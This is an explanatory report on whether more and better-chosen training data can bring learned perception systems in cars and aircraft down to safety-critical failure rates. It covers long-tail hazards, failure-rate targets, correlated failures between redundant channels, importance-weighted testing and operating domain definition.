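# Can more and better-chosen training data make machine learning reliable enough for safety-critical use?

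## How is data supposed to make a learned model safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and anti-lock brakes. Engineers have made some of these systems very dependable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, gives the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

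Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. It handles tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding people in a camera image, so developers want to use it in cars, trains, aircraft and hospitals. But learned models usually make mistakes far more often than a safety engineer could accept from a braking system. One proposed solution is to collect more data and choose it better. Developers would record a very large amount of real operation, find the rare and dangerous moments in it, and train the model on those.

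### Fitting a model to examples

For example, a car's camera system may have to detect people on the road so that the car can brake for them. Developers usually build such a system by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. They gather images, and human annotators draw a box around each person and label it "pedestrian". The model is a neural network, a mathematical function that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a set of boxes and labels.

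Training is a search for good values of those parameters. A loss function puts a number on each mistake: a person missed, a box in the wrong place, a lamp post labelled as a pedestrian. For *n* training images, the quantity to minimise is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is an image, y_i is what the annotators marked in it, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output when its parameters have the values θ, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. The training algorithm changes all the parameters slightly, over and over, each time in a direction that lowers the penalty on a batch of images.

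Because the training target is an average, a rare but dangerous scene has little effect on it. If one image in a million shows a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall, such images supply one-millionth of the terms in the sum. A network that gets this scene wrong every time can have almost the same loss as one that gets it right. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of the fallen rider.

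A low loss on the training images shows only that the network fits those images. The National Academies committee points out that even zero loss guarantees nothing about new images, because the theorems that bound the error on new images rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice. For instance, learning theory has traditionally assumed that every image comes from a single unchanging distribution.

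Developers therefore keep some images out of training. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes data by use. Developers use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. They use validation data to tune the settings that training doesn't change and to catch overfitting, where a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on others. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before the product goes on the market. Once customers are driving, the camera supplies input data, and mistakes on that data can hurt people.

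A good test score predicts performance on the road only as far as the test images resemble the road. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman describes a developer who collects driving data only on sunny days. If the test images come from the same collection, the model may score very well, but the score won't show how it performs in rain. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those met in operation is called distribution shift. Even a small shift can hurt performance. The National Academies committee describes a drone race in which a controller that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. On a slightly altered track, human champions easily outperformed it.

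### Data in place of a written specification

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write a specification of what a component must do, programmers write code to do it, and testers check the code against the specification. For the pedestrian detector, the specification can state the goal, but nobody can describe in terms of pixels what a person looks like, so the training examples have to supply that description. As the National Academies committee puts it, "ML components are specified by their training data."

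This specification is always incomplete, since no one can photograph every person in every posture, coat and light. For cases between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the network's responses vary smoothly. If the network has learned from images of a man in a grey coat at 20 metres and at 40 metres, it ought to respond sensibly to him at 30. The National Academies committee calls this interpolation, though it says it uses the word informally. It is hard to know which new images lie "between" old ones. Measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so a developer can't simply check that the examples are close enough together.

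Examples can also specify something that nobody intended. One image classifier that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. The training images were consistent with that rule, and nothing in them ruled it out. With a written specification a reviewer has some chance of noticing a missing clause. With a network, the National Academies committee considers it impossible to find gaps in coverage by inspecting the parameters. (Coverage is the extent to which every relevant kind of situation appears in the data at all, whatever its frequency.)

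If the data are the specification, then someone should write requirements for the data. Much machine learning instead starts from whatever data already exist, often collected for another purpose. The National Academies committee proposes that designers divide the system's working conditions into scenarios and state, for each one, how much data the model needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. They would collect a first batch, study its variation, and plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the amount of training data, to estimate how much more data a given accuracy target requires. A separate team would write its own requirements and collect its own data for checking the result, so that an oversight by the designers does not carry over into the test.

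### Failure rate, operating domain, hazard type and tail

The failure rate is how often the system does something dangerous, measured per hour, per mile, or per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). It is different from the error rate on images. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame may do no harm if the network finds her in the next, but missing her in fifty frames in a row may kill her.

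A system's operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A system might be restricted to motorways, by day, in good weather. Narrowing the domain removes many situations. For example, a car that never leaves the motorway will seldom meet a pedestrian. But new kinds of vehicle, object and behaviour still turn up within the permitted conditions, so roads remain what the National Academies committee calls an open world.

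A hazard type is a kind of situation that leads to a dangerous failure if the model has not learned to handle it. Spivey and Watson (2024) tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road at night as each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph). The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show limb movement. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), a news report on the tests, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one. Although people wear reflective strips to be seen, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy wearing them.

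Those tests establish that the hazard type exists, but not whether the training data, the sensors or the headlights are at fault. In another case the data are the likely cause. Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or in construction zones. Yellow raincoats are not rare in the world, but Koopman argues that rarity in the training data is what counts, so a heavy parka is a hazard type for a model whose developers collected their images in summer.

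Hazard types connect to the failure rate by simple arithmetic. Suppose a car meets situations of type *i* at a rate of p_i per mile, and fails dangerously in a fraction q_i of them. If the types do not overlap, the overall failure rate per mile is

R = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + p_3 q_3 + …

The track tests measure something like q but not p, because the researchers put the dummy in front of the car every time. Suppose a car met a pedestrian wearing reflective strips in its path once every million miles (an invented figure) and failed every time. These encounters alone would add one dangerous failure per million miles, however well the system handled everyone else.

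The tail is the set of all rare situations in an operating domain, the ones with small p. To explain why ordinary data collection misses them, Koopman imagines someone trying to learn the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the chance that any of the million tickets wins it is about a third of one percent. The sample seems large, but it will almost certainly not include the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similar, except that they have many different causes. If the tail is heavy, these causes add up to a substantial risk even though each is very unlikely.

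### The volume claim and the selection claim

The proposal to make learned models safe with data combines two claims that people often make in the same breath.

The volume claim is that a large enough fleet will meet nearly every type of hazard. If a situation occurs once in 100 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 0.6% chance of ever meeting it, while a fleet that covers 10 billion miles will meet it about a hundred times. Tesla's *The Future of Transport*, a page that promotes the company's driver-assistance software, uses this kind of reasoning when it states that Tesla's more than six million cars collectively go through a lifetime of driving scenarios every 10 minutes. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe driving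 without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity."

Tesla's cars had driven 10 billion miles with the software engaged by May 2026, Carscoops reported, but no company trains on everything its fleet records. The selection claim is that training on a well-chosen part of the data is enough for the model to learn the rare cases. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, described refining 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store, down to the "essential amount" that covers the whole spectrum. He said a random sample of the fleet's data would be mostly boring highway driving.

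Elluswamy listed several ways to choose clips. Explicit triggers save a clip when some condition holds, and small neural networks detect particular scenarios. The company also compares its model's predictions with what then happened. In the pedestrian example, a car could save a clip whenever its driver braked hard for someone the network had not detected. Adding many such clips makes fallen riders and half-hidden people much more common in the training data than on the road, so they count for more in the average error that training minimises.

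Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put more weight on selecting data than on adding more of it. They consider growth in data and computing power necessary but too slow by itself, and want a separate search for the kinds of scene on which a model fails. One hypothesis from their search tool was that a pedestrian detector relied on seeing a head, a torso and legs, and gave too low a score to people whose legs were behind a car bonnet or under draped clothing. Once someone has described a failure this way, engineers can search the archive for more examples, or generate artificial ones where the archive has too few.

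The optimists are mainly developers with large fleets of cars, especially Tesla. The best-known skeptic is Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years and argues that there are too many rare cases for anyone to collect.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of whether more data will make the pedestrian detector safe can mean whether unlimited data could, in principle, lower its failure rate enough. Some failures would remain, because more images of children will not help the detector find a child behind a parked van, whom the camera cannot record. More data might help it detect the pedestrian in reflective strips, provided the camera's image contains enough information to distinguish her from the background.

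Whether developers can collect enough data with the time and money available is a separate question. A method that works with unlimited data is of little use if collecting the last necessary example would take a thousand years. According to the National Academies committee, designers who set an accuracy target for a learned component are weighing the cost of more data against the errors that remain and the cost of guarding against those errors elsewhere in the system. Musk's 10 billion miles is an answer to this practical question, and Koopman's doubt is largely about it too. Koopman does not require developers to catch every rare case, only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. He allows that this may "perhaps" be possible, but thinks it is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it at all.

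A developer must also show that the system is safe enough, which may be impossible even when it is, because failures of the required rarity hardly ever appear in a test of practical length. A test without failures may only mean that the dangerous cases were missing from it. Engineers can hold some objects back from training and measure how well the system recognises them as unfamiliar, but the result is valid only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar objects the system will meet in use. The National Academies committee observes that nobody can check that assumption before the system is deployed.

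## How low must the failure rate be, and how much of that must the model itself supply?

Regulators usually require more harmful failures to be rarer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by severity. A minor failure, which slightly reduces safety margins, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours (10⁻³ per hour). The limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which could kill or seriously injure a few people. For a catastrophic failure, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

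The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. An aircraft with a hundred possible kinds, each at the limit, would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer normally can't meet the target with one extremely good component.

Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail, either per hour or per demand, depending on how the function is used. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. Collision avoidance runs continuously and has a target failure rate per hour, while a manual safety shutdown has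 a target probability of failing when someone uses it. The per-demand figures below come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and apply to functions that act at most once a year. The hourly figures are the standard's limits for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
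| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates in its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one death per 3.3 million hours. This average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and many people would want a machine to do much better.

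### From wrong images to crashes

Machine learning researchers rarely quote failures per hour. George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, said that people in machine learning "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The first figure is a share of test examples, so it must be converted to failures per hour before it can be compared with an hourly target. A pedestrian detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and at 97% accuracy it gets 1,080 of them wrong. If each wrong image counted as a dangerous failure, the failure rate would be about a trillion times higher than a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

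This calculation greatly exaggerates the gap, mainly because most errors are harmless. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement usually doesn't matter, and mistaking a lamp post for a person may only make the car brake needlessly. Tracking software also compensates for brief misses by carrying an object's position forward from one image to the next.

Tracking helps less when successive errors are related. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 3% of images, independently each time, it would miss her in five successive images about once in 40 million cases. But successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hid her in one will probably hide her in the next. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that images remain strongly related until the car has moved about a metre, and are only weakly related after ten metres. A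 car moving at 50 km/h covers ten metres 5,000 times an hour, so on this assumption its 36,000 images an hour amount to only about 5,000 separate tests. The wrong images are therefore grouped into fewer separate failures, but each failure lasts longer and is harder for tracking to bridge.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, built a model that goes from perception errors to collisions. They count a perception error as severe if it would change the car's decision, for example by stopping it from braking, and could lead to a crash with severe or fatal injuries. The error still does no harm unless the car is in a situation where it matters. A car that fails to see the vehicle ahead will not hit it if that vehicle is pulling away. The crash rate is therefore

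λ = λ_p × p_S

where λ_p is the number of severe perception errors per hour and p_S is the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a crash. To estimate p_S, Oboril and colleagues used 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Averaged over the speeds at which people drove, cars spent 19.9% of the time close behind a braking or slower vehicle. Allowing one severe crash per million hours, about eight times better than their estimate for human drivers on German motorways, would therefore mean no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour.

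They then tested PointPillars, a research detector that uses lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. The detector finds around 90% of objects, but 17 of the 25,200 frames contained a severe miss, or about 12 per hour. Under their model, that rate leads to a severe crash every 0.4 hours. To reach a million hours between crashes, the detector would have to be about 2.4 million times better.

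So the gap is about six orders of magnitude instead of twelve. Roughly half of the difference comes from leaving out harmless errors, and the rest from using a less strict target than 10⁻⁹. The result is still only a rough guide. PointPillars is an academic system with one type of sensor, and the researchers pessimistically assumed that every vehicle ahead was stationary. They also counted each frame as a new situation, although the 17 frames came from only three events. Counting events instead gives a crash about every 2.3 hours. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain can blind a sensor and make the car ahead brake at the same moment, which would make the true crash rate higher than estimated.

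### Dividing the target among components

A car can also crash because its brakes fail or its planning software makes a bad decision, so the perception system's failure rate must be lower than the limit for the whole car. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a guide for machine builders, gives the usual rule that the hourly failure rates of all components in the chain must add up to less than the limit for the required safety integrity level (SIL).

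Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how often perception could be allowed to cause a death. They start from one death per 250 million km, roughly the German rate in 2019, and assume that people will want machines to be 10 to 100 times safer than that, with perception causing between a tenth and a half of the remaining deaths. Perception could then cause no more than one death in 5 billion km on the most lenient assumptions, or one in 250 billion km on the strictest. At speeds between 50 and 100 km/h, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The researchers describe both the safety factor and perception's share as ad hoc, so the range reflects what a demanding public might ask for rather than a legal requirement.

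Kläs and colleagues point out that existing standards set no probability targets for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. They argue that learned components need them anyway, since some faults will almost certainly remain and engineers can estimate how often real inputs will trigger them.

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a sign and also gives no warning that it is unsure. They set an illustrative limit of 0.002, or one such failure in 500 signs. The car may also leave the conditions the component was built for (its operating domain), for example by crossing into France or meeting a redesigned sign. If that accounts for 0.0005 of cases, and the component might fail in all of them, these cases use up a quarter of the limit and leave only about 0.0015 for ordinary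 German signs.

At the limit of 0.002 per sign, a car that passed ten stop signs an hour would miss one without warning about every 50 hours, far more often than 10⁻⁸ per hour. A component with that failure rate could be acceptable only if something else, such as a map of sign locations, caught nearly all of its failures.

### What a second channel adds

Engineers call each separate route to the same decision a channel. For example, a car might use a camera as one channel for detecting pedestrians and lidar as another, and brake if either detects someone. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in danger. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if the lidar misses 1% of the people the camera misses, both miss the same person about once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often.

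Such a shared failure is a common-cause failure: one situation defeats a system and its backup together. Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares. The formula gives these results:

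| Correlation ρ | Joint failures if each channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 | What each channel needs for 1 joint failure in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 17,000 | about 1 in 60 million |

If the channels' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the backup cuts the failure rate by less than half, so each channel must be nearly as reliable as the whole system.

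Assuming independence can therefore make a modest amount of data appear to support a very low failure rate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the estimated probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

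Werling and colleagues assume, as a first assumption for the example, that the sensors fail independently. If this is slightly wrong, and one situation in 10,000 blinds two of the sensors at once, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate. There would also be a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters did not include that situation.

### Why channels share failures

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separate teams writing programs to the same specification would make unrelated mistakes, as many software engineers in the 1980s hoped. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence decision, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

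Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x, so that the average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure probability *p*. For two versions developed independently,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

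The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose, for example, that 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. Two versions both fail on 1 in 100,000, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be small or even negative, so two channels with opposite weaknesses could in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

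Training data help determine which inputs are hard for a learned model. If a fleet has never recorded a fallen motorcyclist, every network trained on its data lacks that example, however different the networks are. Gottschalk and colleagues tested pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their failures had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on photographs. Changing the networks' structure or starting values made almost no difference. Training them on separate sets of images reduced the correlation most, but only to about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs.

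The networks' errors were also most alike when the networks were most confident. On the half of the letters where the two networks were surest, the correlation between their errors was at least 0.96. This weakens any backup that takes over only when a model's confidence is low. The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated mistakes, but each network then became less accurate. These were toy problems, and even on letters the networks got around 10% of the images wrong. The same correlations may not hold for models that fail once in 10,000 demands, but they show that separate training runs don't guarantee independence.

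Using different sensors seems to help more. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.16 between their misses. Over all distances the correlation is about 0.4, partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

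The two detectors also had some of the differing weaknesses that Littlewood and Miller had in mind. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. But these are public research models tested one frame at a time, and a commercial system with tracking should miss far fewer nearby objects. The correlation between the two detectors' ordinary misses may also differ from the correlation between the rare misses that kill people.

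Direct sunlight may blind a camera while radar keeps working, but some faults affect every sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies calibration errors as a more difficult case. If the software has the wrong positions for the sensors, it will combine their measurements incorrectly even though each sensor still appears to work.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Under that rule, two networks trained on the same recordings would count as one component, and the failure of one component is not allowed to cause a catastrophe. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

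### Backups in use

The oldest backup is the driver. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose steering force has a fixed limit, so that the driver can always overpower it. Drifting out of the lane once in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, because the driver will probably correct it. If the driver is allowed to look away, that rate is no longer acceptable, and the sensors and software must meet much stricter targets.

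Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, lidar and radar, and have a separate check on the car's decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard validation layer, partly based on AI, that compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any path that risks a collision. The layer can catch a bad plan even if nobody foresaw the situation that led to it. But it can protect a pedestrian only if its own information includes her, so its value depends on how much of its perception it shares with the main system.

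A simpler safeguard can still prevent many harmful failures. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019), researchers trained a network to control a simulated robot, studied the harmful failures that appeared in testing, and added a safety function to prevent them. In one example, the function reduced harmful failures 700-fold, and the robot still usually completed its task. But the researchers designed it around failures they had already seen, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle types of hazard that testing never revealed.

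Driverless taxi companies also employ remote assistants, who advise a car when it cannot handle a situation itself. Koopman thinks these services are not currently viable without remote assistants, except in very restricted conditions. For this to work, the car must detect that it needs help, which is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid making a new mistake. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds or longer. A remote assistant can therefore help a car that has stopped at a confusing roadworks site, but not one that has two seconds to brake for a child. Remote assistance also has a common-cause problem, because a power cut can leave many cars needing help at once, and there may not be enough assistants to respond.

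Developers can also narrow the operating domain. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where crashes are less violent. But the car has to detect when it has left these conditions. The National Academies committee warns that if the car uses a learned component for this, such as one that detects fog, that component will also make errors.

### What remains for the model

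Suppose perception is allowed to cause one fatal failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour), near the lenient end of the range from Gottschalk and colleagues. How often the model may fail then depends on the share of its failures that the backup doesn't catch.

| Backup | Fatal failures the model may make, before the backup acts |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Misses 60% of the model's failures | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
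| Misses 16% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Misses 1% | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Independent, and fails on 1 demand in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ per hour |

Training data would therefore have to reduce the model's own failure rate to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The 10⁻⁴ target requires a degree of independence between channels that nobody has shown for learned ones. With correlations like those measured so far, adding a second learned channel relaxes the 10⁻⁸ target by less than a factor of ten. A backup that caught 99% of the model's failures would relax it a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would still require the model itself to be extremely reliable.

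## What makes data representative when the dangerous situations are rare?

A model that is allowed to fail only once in a million hours must handle situations that most drivers never meet. Laws and standards usually address this by requiring "representative" training data. But people use that word for three different properties, and data with one often lack the other two.

In statistics, data are representative if their mix of situations matches what the system will meet in operation. If a tenth of all driving happens in rain, about a tenth of the recordings should show rain. A developer can get such data by recording a random sample of ordinary driving.

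Other people mean that the data covers every kind of situation at least once, so one snowstorm is enough to cover snow. Safety engineers may instead want each situation to count in proportion to its risk, which is how often it occurs multiplied by the harm if the model gets it wrong. Koopman argues that in life-critical systems risk matters more than frequency.

These aims lead to very different data sets. Suppose that of every 10,000 pedestrians a car passes, 9,890 are on the pavement, 100 are crossing in front of it and 10 are lying in the road. Suppose also that missing someone who is crossing does 500 times as much harm, on average, as missing someone on the pavement, and that missing someone lying in the road does 1,000 times as much. With these invented figures, a developer who had room for 10,000 clips would choose roughly as follows:

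| Pedestrian | Clips if the data match operation | Clips if each kind gets an equal share | Clips if risk sets the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the pavement | 9,890 | 3,333 | 1,400 |
| Crossing | 100 | 3,333 | 7,200 |
| Lying in the road | 10 | 3,333 | 1,400 |

Weighting by risk includes far more clips of people lying in the road than a random sample would. But it can still leave out a situation that is rare enough. If only one pedestrian in 100 million were lying in the road, the same calculation would assign 0.02 of 10,000 clips to such pedestrians, which in practice means none, though good coverage would still require some.

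Random sampling has the same problem with much more common hazards. If a car meets a hazard once in 10 million miles, a random sample of 1 million miles will contain 0.1 examples on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. So even a sample that matches operation as closely as its size allows will probably leave the hazard out. The developer would need about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one example, and about 10 billion miles to collect a thousand.

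This gap is harder to notice than the absence of a whole category, such as rain. Koopman's example is a dry road that is slippery from spilled oil or sand. The developer has recorded plenty of driving on dry roads, so nothing obvious is missing from the data.

### Measuring a failure rate with enriched data

Developers can deliberately add rare cases to create enriched data, in which rare or dangerous situations are more common than in operation. If they test a model on this data, however, the share of clips it gets wrong is no longer its failure rate on the road.

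Statisticians correct for this with importance weights. Each example *x* gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / s(x)

where p(x) is the probability of meeting that situation in operation and s(x) is the probability with which the developer sampled it. The estimated failure rate for *n* test examples is then

(1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × e(x_i)

where e(x_i) is 1 if the model fails on example x_i and 0 if it succeeds. A situation that is 500 times too common in the test counts for one five-hundredth as much, so on average the estimate equals the operational failure rate.

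In the pedestrian example, one person in 1,000 is lying in the road. Suppose a developer builds a test from 5,000 clips of people lying in the road and 5,000 clips of everyone else. The weights are 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for the people lying down and 0.999/0.5, or about 2, for the others. If the detector misses 1,000 of the people lying down and one of the others, it has failed on 10% of the clips. The weighted failure rate is

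(1,000 × 0.002 + 1 × 2) / 10,000 = 0.0004

or one missed pedestrian in 2,500. Half of those failures involve people lying in the road. In a random sample of 10,000 clips, the detector would have met about ten such people and missed about two, so the developer could easily have overlooked the weakness. In return, the estimate for everyone else is less certain, because it now depends on one miss in 5,000 clips.

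Weighting can't make up for situations missing from the data. If no clip shows a fallen motorcyclist, there is no result to weight, and the estimate leaves that hazard out. The clips of each kind must also resemble the real cases. If all 5,000 people lying in the road were actors on a sunlit test track, the test would measure how often the detector misses actors in good light, which could differ from how often it misses people on real roads.

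The operational probability is often unknown as well. If people lying in the road were one in 100 pedestrians instead of one in 1,000, the same test results would imply a failure rate of about 0.0022, and if they were one in 10,000, about 0.00022. The test can't show which proportion is right, because the developer chose the mix of pedestrians in it. Someone would have to count such people in a random sample of driving. For a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles, 100 million miles would yield only about ten sightings, and the estimated frequency could easily be wrong by a third. Importance weights therefore reduce the miles needed to learn how a model handles a hazard, but not the miles needed to learn how common the hazard is.

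One response is to train the model for a range of possible frequencies. The National Academies committee proposes public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would then train a model to keep the risk below a set limit for every probability distribution in a given range. If the share of people lying in the road might be as high as one in 100, the detector could miss only about 2% of them, instead of 20%, and still keep its overall failure rate at 0.0004. The committee warns that a single model trained this way may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. For example, a car might brake for every dark patch on the road.

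Importance weights are less useful in training, because they restore each situation's share of normal operation, and a fallen rider then hardly affects the loss. A developer who wants the network to learn the rare case has to leave the weights out or multiply them by the harm a mistake would cause. But a network trained on data in which half of all pedestrians are lying down may detect people lying down where there are none, so the developer still needs ordinary driving data to check for false alarms.

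### Listing the conditions: an example from aviation

To measure coverage, someone must first list what the data should cover. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, describes a method for aviation in which engineers list the parameters that define the operating domain, the range of allowed values for each and, where relevant, how often the values occur. Environmental parameters include temperature, wind and ice, as well as brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters include altitude and speed. System health parameters specify whether the model must keep working after a fault such as a sensor failure.

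Their worked example is a learned component for use during take-off. Its specification allows speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the engineers must either exclude them or extend the range, perhaps to Mach 0.5. If they overlook the problem, they will discover the missing requirement only when a cargo aircraft uses the component.

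The engineers also have too little data on take-offs below sea level. They therefore make this gap an explicit limit on the learned model by restricting it to altitudes of zero and above. The rest of the component must handle anything lower.

Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data into categories according to where each point lies in relation to the specified domain:

| Category | Meaning | Example from take-off |
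|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, with correct values | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | A moderate speed at exactly sea level, the model's lowest altitude |
| Corner case | At a corner of the domain, where limits meet | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level, for the component as a whole |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
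| Inlier | An error has put false values inside the domain | The outlier above, after an error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the listed ranges, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, to which the model responds as if the speed were Mach 0.225 |

With only two parameters, engineers can check coverage directly. Dividing the take-off domain into steps of Mach 0.05 and 1,000 feet gives fewer than 140 cells, so engineers can count the recorded flights in each. If some cells are empty, they can collect more data or narrow the domain.

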